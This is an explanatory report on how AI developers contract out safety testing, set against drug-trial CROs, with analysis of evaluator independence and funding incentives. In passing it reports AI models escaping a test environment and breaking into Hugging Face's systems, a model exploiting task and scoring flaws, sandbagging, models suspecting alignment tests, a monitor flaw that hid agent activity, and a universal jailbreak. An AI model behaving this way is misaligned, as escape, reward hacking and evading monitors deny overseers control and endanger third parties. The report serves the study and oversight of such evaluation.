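# Outsourcing AI safety testing to third-party vendors: effects on quality and independence

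## How safety testing is contracted out in AI and in drug trials

In outsourced AI safety testing, an organization other than a model's developer tests the model for danger or checks the developer's own evidence that it is safe. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The outside tester may be a consultancy, a startup, a nonprofit or a government institute. Some testers charge the developer and some refuse its money, but nearly all need its permission to examine a model before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on developers' voluntary cooperation.

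Drug companies have contracted out their testing for decades. They hire contract research organizations (CROs) to run all or part of a clinical trial, and regulators use the results in deciding whether to allow the drug onto the market. Drug trials therefore provide a long record of what happens when a company hires the people who test its product.

### What an AI safety test produces

An AI safety test, usually called an evaluation, gives a model a series of tasks and records what it does. The result may be a score on a set of virology questions, a transcript of the model trying to break into a practice computer network, or a biologist's ratings of the model's laboratory advice. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes such results as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

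Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own policies call for extra safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must judge whether the safeguards work well enough to proceed. Outside testers can help with both judgments, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for example by confirming that the internal tests measure the ability in question or by examining the safeguards. The developer usually publishes a summary in a system card, a report released with a new model.

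A low score is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the tester made. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Elicitation depends partly on what the developer provides. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it could answer the questions, so testers often ask for a version without the refusals.

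### Who does the testing

AI developers do most safety testing themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside testing that the company uses. In the first, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams test how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. The teams working on biology and cybersecurity received versions both with and without safeguards.

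In the second form, outsiders review the developer's methods without rerunning the tests. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, it had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few organizations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI sent reviewers its results and a description of its procedure. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for turning down other recommendations.

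The third form is the expert panel. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited specialists to work through biological scenarios they had devised, using a version of the model that answers any request. The specialists then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

These testers are funded in different ways. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and reports that some decline. It says payment does not depend on the result. The startup Haize Labs took payment, and Sherwood News reported that it had worked for OpenAI as a red-teamer, attacking a model to find its weak points. A nonprofit that turns down fees has to raise money elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems act on their own, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million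 in six months.

Other contributors write questions, translate them or label the answers without running the tests, and they may have no say in what happens to their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labor even among government institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and impersonation, and it translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

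The pool of specialists is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private specialists, many of which focus on particular risks. The public ones it lists include the US and UK institutes, CAISI and AISI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to develop tests. Governments can build the tests themselves, hire contractors to build them, or give grants to third parties to build them, and AI companies can also build them.

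### How much of the testing is external

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the best available count of who does this testing. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organization behind it and that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, developers did 68% internally, and other organizations did the remaining 166 or so.

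Several developers used the same few outside testers, and in some cases a developer funded a tester that helped evaluate its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied most of the money. This concentration was significantly greater than chance allocation would produce. A tester that refuses developers' fees may therefore depend on a handful of other funders.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses undisclosed tests, both those that developers commissioned from outsiders and those they ran themselves, so the true share of outside work could be higher or lower than 32%. Disclosure also varies widely between companies. According to Sherwood News, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o is about 10,000 words long and Meta's for Llama 3 is about 3,000. A count of evaluations also gives a short quiz the same weight as weeks of expert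 work.

The balance between internal and external testing looks different for harms such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 third-party sources and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The 68% figure is therefore the internal share of the tests that developers choose to cite at release, not of all research on what models do.

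### The embedding pledges of autumn 2026

Until 2026, outside testers mostly worked through an API, a connection that let them send requests to a model from their own computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which testers, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to internal systems, records and staff.

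In the first attempt, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR judged the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

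Then in July, during internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Public commitments followed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft later voiced general support for the idea. The main steps after Amodei's pledge were these:

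- 12 September: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge, a date that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives in a critical review of what came of it.
- 18 September: Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).
- 22 September: OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. These included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported.
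- 15 October: Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.
- 16 November: OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

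OpenAI's four assessors have different jobs. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. METR's first task covers a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. He welcomed the program as a whole but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

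Several safety researchers agreed with him in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. For now, "embedded" can mean anything from broad access across a company to a narrow assignment on its premises.

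### The path of a drug trial

A company testing a new asthma drug is the trial's sponsor. It starts the trial, usually pays for it and is accountable to the regulator for it. Before the first patient enrolls, the sponsor finalizes a protocol, a document that specifies who may take part, what dose they receive, what the doctors will measure and how the statisticians will analyze the results.

The sponsor then hires a CRO. A full-service CRO selects the doctors and clinics (the trial's "sites"), helps recruit patients, watches for side effects, audits the sites, and manages and analyzes the data. A doctor or nurse at a site measures each patient's breathing and records the results, and every later table and graph depends on these records. The site sends the data to the CRO, which passes them to the sponsor, which submits them to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).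 The regulator can inspect the site, the CRO, or the sponsor. The sponsor remains ultimately responsible for the data even after hiring a CRO.

Early CROs were specialists, according to *Clinical trials integrity* (2001), an account from the CROs' side. One might supply statistical advice, another the staff who visited sites to check that they followed the rules. Full-service firms emerged gradually and took on more of the regulatory and ethical risk as they grew.

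By 2015, many large sponsors were outsourcing whole trials to contract research organizations (CROs). That year, Hennig, Hundt and colleagues surveyed members of Germany's association of research-based drug companies for *Current practice and perspectives in CRO oversight*. Of the 25 companies they approached, 18 took part, and all 18 used CROs. In 55% of the questionnaires, companies described full outsourcing, in which a CRO performs all or nearly all of the work. Of the companies that outsourced fully, 93% relied on preferred providers, CROs that receive a series of trials from the same sponsor.

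Sponsors check on these firms both before and during trials. When choosing a CRO, they consider their past experience with it, its costs and its staff's qualifications, and 69% of survey respondents audited it before the trial began. All respondents audited CROs during trials at least sometimes, but only 21% made this mandatory. Most of the people who wrote the survey worked for drug companies, and its questions were about company procedures, so the answers are good evidence of how sponsors organize oversight but weak evidence of whether the data were sound.

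The Dutch research group SOMO studied outsourced drug trials in India, Argentina, Brazil and Peru. Its report, *Putting Contract Research Organisations on the Radar*, found that drug companies had elaborate systems for managing their contractors, but that nobody could independently verify how those systems worked. The ICML paper on AI was similarly limited, because it could map only the relationships that companies and funders had made public.

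### Four meanings of independence

*Clinical trials integrity* argues that a contract research organization (CRO), unlike a sponsor, has no interest in how a study turns out. The CRO does not own the drug, but a preferred provider does have an interest in winning its next contract, so it may still care about the result. A testing arrangement can be independent in at least four ways, and it may be independent in some of them but not others.

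| | Drug trial run by a CRO | AI test by an outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Usually the sponsor | The developer, a philanthropic funder or a government |
| Who chooses the tester? | The sponsor, though the CRO may choose the sites | Usually the developer, since it grants access |
| Who controls the method? | Mainly the sponsor, through the protocol | The tester, the developer or both, depending on the agreement |
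| Who controls publication? | The contract, but the regulator receives the data | The contract, often with a review by the developer first |

METR's work at Anthropic shows how the answers can differ. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it decided to let METR in. Anthropic defines independence largely by the first row of the table, saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. It says they should not depend on the company operationally either, which is harder for evaluators who work in the company's offices and on its systems.

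Adan and colleagues define independence mainly in terms of control. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgment about how to test and how to interpret the results, and to report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests over time. Among the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examined, those that designed their own tests but did not control the resources achieved at most partial independence. The sample is small, and most of the projects did not concern catastrophic risk. The same problem still applies to a well-funded American nonprofit, because a developer that controls access to the model can end the work by withdrawing it.

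The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to turn some of these conditions into a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum terms for access, resources, the evaluator's freedom of analysis and openness about methods. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also addresses contingent payment, meaning a fee that depends on what the tester finds.

### Two meanings of quality

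Quality also has two meanings. One is what drug regulators call data integrity, which means that records are complete, accurate and traceable to what the tester observed. A nurse who invents a blood pressure reading compromises data integrity, as does an AI tester who loses transcripts or scores them carelessly.

Another question is whether a test measures the danger in question. Adan and colleagues draw a similar line between technical adequacy and fit to the setting where people will use the system. A test can be technically adequate and still not fit that setting. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of Anthropic's Claude, known as "Hacker-Opus", that had learned to chase rewards in training. It was strongly inclined to join in a simulated repeat of the Hugging Face attack. The records of Anthropic's automated alignment tests may have been accurate, but the tests did not detect severe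 misalignment in the model.

Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it hoped at the time to become an embedded evaluator, and it has since become one. But the dates support the argument, since a test just before release cannot prevent an accident during internal testing.

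### How far the comparison holds

Drug trials and AI tests have the same commercial structure. In both, a company with a large stake in the result often pays the tester, usually selects it and can decline to hire it again. Evidence from drug trials about the effects of payment, repeat business and contract terms should therefore apply reasonably well to AI testing. So should evidence about record-keeping, since contractors in both fields can skimp on the work.

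The comparison is weaker for the products being tested. A drug's composition stays the same throughout a trial and when the company later sells it, but an AI developer keeps retraining its model, connecting it to new tools and giving it new permissions. The system may therefore have changed by the time anyone reads a test result. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a copy of the internal setup made for remote testers soon goes out of date. On the other hand, a second tester with the same access can often rerun an AI test in days, while repeating a large drug trial takes years.

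The sponsor of a trial must also name an endpoint beforehand, such as the number of asthma attacks in a year, and a regulator reads the data and can refuse approval. AI has few agreed endpoints for dangers such as deception. Some laws have begun to call for outside assessment, but no regulator examines the full test data of every new model before release. Dave and colleagues credit mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting with keeping measurement honest in fields like clinical trials. If contractors are found to produce sound trial data, those checks may be a large part of the reason, so the finding would not show that AI testers do equally well without them.

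The last difference is that an AI model, unlike a drug, can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. It may then hide what it is able to do, which researchers call sandbagging. Drug trials have a related problem with patients, who may behave differently because they know they are in a trial, and researchers deal with this by not telling them whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo. AI testers can try to make the test look like ordinary work, or they can read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Some cases of sandbagging may be impossible to detect without that reasoning. OpenAI gave several outside organizations access to it for GPT-5.

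## The case for paying outside testers

AI developers and the firms that test for them give three reasons for paid testing: outsiders have skills the developer lacks, they catch mistakes a team misses in its own work, and they need a steady income to do this at the scale required. The first two reasons support outside testing however it is funded, so a critic of paid testing can accept them and dispute only the third, which is the argument for fees.

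### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the fullest statement of the developers' view. It describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or are considering, and groups outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

An outside tester can check a developer's results by rerunning a test with the same prompts and scoring, usually when the first result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research on its own, those tests are worth rerunning. A second run can expose a programming error, a biased scoring method or a score that changes when someone rewords the prompt slightly.

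Outsiders can also check a result without running any tests themselves. They can examine a test's design, such as whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they can review the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. A common flaw in such arguments is treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

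Robustness work tests the same safety claim by a different method. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well a model works alone, and Apollo Research has techniques for detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Other testers attack the safeguards as a criminal might, by wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation or writing a chemical's name in an unusual notation. If several teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, an error in any one method is less likely to explain it.

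In supplementation, outside testers act more like extra staff and are not there to judge the developer's claims. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's internal use, or a security firm might provide more testers in the busy weeks before a release.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near one may also need robustness testing. The developer decides which testing to do. The Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing.

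OpenAI's three forms of outside work fit this scheme fairly well. Independent evaluations fall under robustness, since the outside teams bring their own methods, and methodology reviews fall under confirmation. Expert panels are closest to supplementation, although OpenAI also included the panels' scores in its overall assessment before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

How much a fee matters depends on the purpose of the work. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer is doing ordinary contract work, and readers of the results lose little if the developer pays for it. But if the developer hires the same biologist to confirm that a model is safe, the value of that judgment to outsiders depends on the biologist's freedom to conclude that the model is unsafe. The Forum asks for independence in confirmation and robustness work, but by this it mostly means separation from the people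 who built or first tested the model. It even allows a developer's own employees to do open-ended robustness testing if they are separate enough from the original team.

### How outside advice changed the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's main example of useful outside advice is the methodology review of gpt-oss. The review concerned whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cyberattacks, a danger level OpenAI defines in its safety policy.

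OpenAI did the retraining itself and then spent several weeks with outside reviewers. It gave them records of the model's test runs and details of the retraining method, and it collected their recommendations in a structured form. Some of these led OpenAI to change the final retraining procedure. In its research paper and the system card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected others.

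OpenAI credits outside reviewers with changing the procedure of its retraining experiment, though not the conclusion. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a test they have no means of running. A retraining method that is too weak would make the model look safer than it is, and a specialist can spot that weakness from a written description. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, so the reviewers could easily have missed any programming mistake in OpenAI's experiment.

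### What outside testers have found

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contains stronger examples. In one, METR estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon," the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. METR then reviewed the successful runs and found that in some of them the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

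Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But when Apollo read the model's written reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do when it did not suspect a test.

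In the third example, UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the pattern automatically through long exchanges.

These cases support the premise that outsiders bring valuable skills, but they are much weaker evidence that developers should pay for testing. UK AISI is a public body and donors fund METR, so some of the most useful outside work has come from organizations that do not depend on developers' fees.

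### Why testers need money

The argument for fees is that they would allow more testing organizations to exist and to work more thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organizations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combined skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. It argued that outside testing could not reach the necessary depth and scale without a clear economic model. The Forum's members would buy these services, so they have an interest in a large supply and in a funding model that leaves them as the customers.

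Money also affects the results directly. UK AISI ran models through simulated computer networks and raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who could afford only 10 million tokens per attempt would have reported that the models were less dangerous. Underfunded tests of dangerous abilities therefore tend to give false reassurance, which is the best argument, on grounds of quality, for having developers pay outside testers.

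Testers need technical help from developers. A model's performance on long tasks depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a task grows longer. An outside tester who did not know to use compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on drawing out its models' full ability and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex. This help makes the tests more accurate, but testers then learn how to test a model partly from the company that sells it.

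OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It gives the same reason for the offer, that the field needs to be well funded and sustainable. OpenAI doesn't let payment depend on the result, which prevents the crudest form of influence, a bonus for a clean report. The rule doesn't remove the tester's hope of another contract or OpenAI's contractual right to approve publications in advance. Control over publication has been disputed across the industry, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported such disputes involving both OpenAI and Anthropic.

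Testers can seek donations instead of charging fees. METR has secured $71 million in commitments this way, but it is one of the best-known organizations in the field. A newer group with a narrow specialty, such as testing for help with chemical weapons, may have no donors. Fees from developers would make testers less dependent on the few sources that now supply most of the money for evaluations, but more dependent on the companies they test.

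Even some of the strictest advocates of independence accept developers paying outside testers. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations asked all leading developers to take in embedded evaluators. They did not ask evaluators to refuse fees, but they opposed any payment that depends on the findings, as does the Forum's AEF-1 standard, and they wanted funding to continue after an unflattering report. They also objected to evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, a problem raised by a deal announced the same day.

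### The Anthropic–Accenture agreement

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work under the agreement Anthropic announced on September 18, 2026. The work covers evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and conducting alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Anthropic said embedding would let the evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. The evaluators could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic added that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that many details of the arrangement were still unsettled.

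Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as committing the money, but Anthropic said they "expect to invest" it. The planned investment is for building up a business, not for buying a particular set of tests. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, so investors evidently thought the partnership would be good for the firm.

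Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said this is not the best arrangement. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic therefore defends payment by the developer only as a stopgap, which is a narrower defense than OpenAI's view that such payment is a normal part of a healthy field.

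Accenture and Anthropic had close business ties before the evaluation agreement. In December 2025, they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's model Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). By the time of the agreement, Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Accenture therefore buys Anthropic's products, sells services based on them and now evaluates them.

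One argument for choosing Accenture is scale. The planned investment of at least $2 billion is far more than any nonprofit tester has raised, and a large consultancy can recruit and train people faster than a group of a few dozen researchers. Accenture also has experience helping companies and governments in many industries use AI, which Anthropic expects it to bring to the evaluations.

Experience installing AI systems would help with some safety testing. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent move money between accounts. A consultant who has installed such systems knows which permissions staff grant and which checks they skip when busy, and can design a more realistic test of the safeguards. This experience is less relevant to testing whether a model in training has learned to deceive its developer. For that, Anthropic depends on Faculty's specialists and the other evaluators it has brought in.

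### Whether a business partner can judge

Accenture should not be an embedded evaluator by the open letter's standard. The signatories wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, and Accenture's joint business group with the developer, which has 30,000 trained staff, is plainly significant. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio and Transluce, nonprofits that do the same kind of testing, so they have a stake in who gets the work. Many others are academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about AI.

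As a large customer, Accenture has good reason to look for faults that would hurt it or its clients, such as Claude leaking confidential files or deleting a database. It has much less reason to look for the dangers that most concern safety testers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would mostly be people who never bought anything from Accenture or Anthropic.

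Accenture also sells consulting services and has built a whole practice around Claude. If it reported that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, its own report would cast doubt on projects its consultants had already delivered and on others they hoped to win. It would lose much more than an ordinary customer, which could switch to a rival model with little loss.

Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI days before its similar deal with Anthropic in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Constellation Research thought both developers needed partners like Accenture to reach business customers, so Anthropic could not lightly drop the firm after a critical report. This makes Accenture less vulnerable to pressure than a startup with a single client. But the OpenAI partnership also gives Accenture a greater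 stake in AI sales generally. It has more reason to avoid findings that would make its clients wary of both developers than to favor Anthropic over OpenAI.

None of this shows that Faculty's evaluators will shade their findings, and they may well be excellent. But an outsider who reads a favorable report cannot tell whether the model was safe or the evaluator was lenient. Accenture is therefore a reasonable choice to supplement Anthropic's own testing, where Anthropic is the main user of the results and wants them to be right, but a poor choice as the only source of public confirmation. Anthropic has partly addressed this by also bringing in METR and SecureBio, but this helps only if they examine some of the same questions as Accenture, because otherwise nobody is checking Accenture's part.

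### When a tester's reputation protects its judgment

Contract research organizations (CROs) have long answered such worries by arguing that a specialist firm with many clients depends on its reputation for sound data. Falsifying a trial to please one sponsor would put its work for all the others at risk. AI testers can make the same argument. It is a serious one, but its strength depends on how much of the firm's income comes from each client and how likely a dishonest report is to be discovered.

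Simple arithmetic shows how. Let *s* be the share of a tester's income that comes from one client, and suppose that the client will leave if it gets an honest but damaging report. Let *p* be the chance that a softened report would later be exposed, and *L* the share of income that the tester would lose if it were. Looking only at money, the tester does better by being honest when

*p* × *L* > *s*.

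If a firm has ten equal clients and exposure would ruin it completely, it earns more by being honest if the chance of exposure is above 10%. With two equal clients, the chance must be above 50%. If exposure would cost only half the firm's income, the ten-client firm needs a chance above 20%, and the two-client firm never earns more by being honest. These figures are invented, and many testers would be honest even at a loss. But the example shows that having many clients encourages honesty only if no single client is very large and exposure is likely enough and costly enough.

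Drug trials meet some of these conditions. A regulator can inspect a CRO and refuse to rely on its data, which would hurt every sponsor that had hired the firm, so sponsors have their own reason to choose contractors that regulators trust. Long-term relationships work against this, however, because a preferred provider that loses a sponsor loses a whole series of trials.

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a small testing specialist may earn a large share of its income from one of them. But because testing is all it does, it would also lose nearly everything if its reputation collapsed. Accenture is large enough that the evaluation fee is unlikely to matter much, but a damaging report could put its wider Claude business at risk. And a lenient evaluation, even if exposed, would probably not drive away clients who hire Accenture for tax software or supply chains.

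The chance that a bad report will be exposed varies with the type of test. If a tester declares a public model's safeguards strong, thousands of users will start trying to break them on the day of release, and a bad report may be discredited within a week. But almost nobody else can check an embedded evaluator's report that a developer manages its unreleased models well. Reputation therefore protects least against bad reports in embedded work, unless a second evaluator has the same access or the first can publish enough evidence for others to judge.

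The buyer must also want a tester with a reputation for accuracy. Drug companies consider cost and past experience when they choose a contract research organization (CRO), and an AI developer might likewise prefer a tester known for being quick and discreet. A developer has reason to pay for a strict tester when customers, insurers or governments know which testers are strict and give their reports more weight. If they treat all outside tests as equally good, a lenient tester can give the developer the same public credibility with less risk of bad news.

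## The case that a tester hired by the developer is not independent

Critics of paid testing argue that a developer that can choose its testers can unintentionally put pressure on their findings. Weil (2026) makes this case about private auditors of AI companies in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Bak-Coleman (2026) extends it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* to testers who take no fees but share donors and staff with the industry. Neither accuses the testers of dishonesty.

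### Why a tester might soften a report unasked

The argument starts with the developer's choice of tester. OpenAI picked the four organizations in its embedded program. For at least one of them, Transluce, OpenAI must also approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These checks are sensible for people who will see company secrets, but they also let OpenAI reject individual testers.

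The developer can also decline to invite the tester back. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while the terms of the fuller assessment are still open.

A tester's access depends on the developer even during a job. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR reported that the pilot already appears to give less access than Altman pledged.

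Testers who expect bad news to make the next contract or request harder to get have an incentive to soften it, even if nobody at the developer asks them to. A tester deciding whether to call an ambiguous result "concerning" or "inconclusive" can work out which word the client would prefer.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes another way leniency can spread, even if no tester alters its report. Suppose five testers sincerely disagree about how much evidence of danger should count against a model. If a developer hires the most lenient of them, the report will be honest, but the public will see only the most favorable of the five opinions. Competition between testers makes this worse because the strict ones lose business.

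Weil's main evidence is the history of credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies issuing securities shopped for an agency that would approve them, and the agencies came under pressure to be lenient. This history supports the idea that testers go easy on the companies that hire them, but Weil doesn't cite an AI tester that lost work over a harsh report. Issuers also needed good ratings to sell their securities, whereas few AI developers have needed a passing grade to release a model.

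That may change as governments attach legal consequences to private audits. Connecticut has created a pilot under which up to five licensed organizations could certify AI companies, and certification would help a company defend itself in court. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organization's standards. Weil reported in July that the bill had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September as a law setting standards for such organizations (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

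When passing a safety test brings legal protection, a developer has more to gain from finding a lenient tester. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Defenders of private auditing often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has certified electrical products for more than a century and now charges the manufacturers. Weil replies that people who buy electrical products want strict tests because a faulty product might injure them. Much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a runaway model, so buyers put less pressure on the developer to hire a strict tester.

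Weil doubts that governments could prevent lenient auditing by revoking licenses, because officials would need enough expertise to second-guess auditors' technical judgments, and the lack of that expertise was the reason for using private auditors. He proposes that insurers do the verifying, since they would pay for their own mistakes.

### What an honest report can cost

An invented example shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose a tester earns $1 million from each job for a developer. The developer renews the contract 90% of the time after a clean report and 50% of the time after a critical one.

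Let *N* be the number of future jobs the tester can expect after a clean report, assuming that all its later reports are clean too. It has a 90% chance of getting one more job, after which it can again expect *N* more. So

*N* = 0.9 × (1 + *N*), which gives *N* = 9.

After a critical report, the tester has a 50% chance of getting the next job. If it gets that job and writes clean reports from then on, it can expect nine more, so its expected total is 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5 future jobs. That is four fewer than the nine it could expect after a clean report, a loss of $4 million, or four times what it earned from the job it reported on.

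Now suppose a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed. The tester does better financially by being honest only if exposure would cost it more than $80 million ($4 million ÷ 0.05). Losing this client would cost it only the nine expected jobs, worth $9 million. The rest would have to come from other losses, such as other clients leaving or a court awarding damages.

The result depends heavily on how the developer reacts to criticism. In each row below, the chance of renewal after a clean report is still 90%.

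| Chance of renewal after a critical report | Expected future jobs | Cost of candor | Penalty needed at a 5% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $9 million | $180 million |
| 50% | 5 | $4 million | $80 million |
| 80% | 8 | $1 million | $20 million |
| 90% | 9 | $0 | $0 |

The calculation overstates the temptation because it leaves out the tester's conscience and counts a dollar earned in ten years as worth the same as a dollar today. But even a modest drop in the chance of renewal, from 90% to 80%, costs the tester as much as the fee for one job.

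### Paying the tester and choosing the tester

In the last row of the table, the developer still pays $1 million for every job, but the tester loses nothing by being honest. The pressure in this example comes entirely from the report's effect on whether the tester gets the next contract. A developer could remove that effect and still pay the tester, for instance by committing in advance to a fixed number of assessments, or by agreeing that the tester will leave after a set term whatever it finds.

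The pressure can also exist without a fee. A nonprofit that tests models for free may badly want to return, because access to unreleased models supports its research and attracts donors. If a critical report would cut its chance of returning from 90% to 50%, then, like a paid tester, it has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

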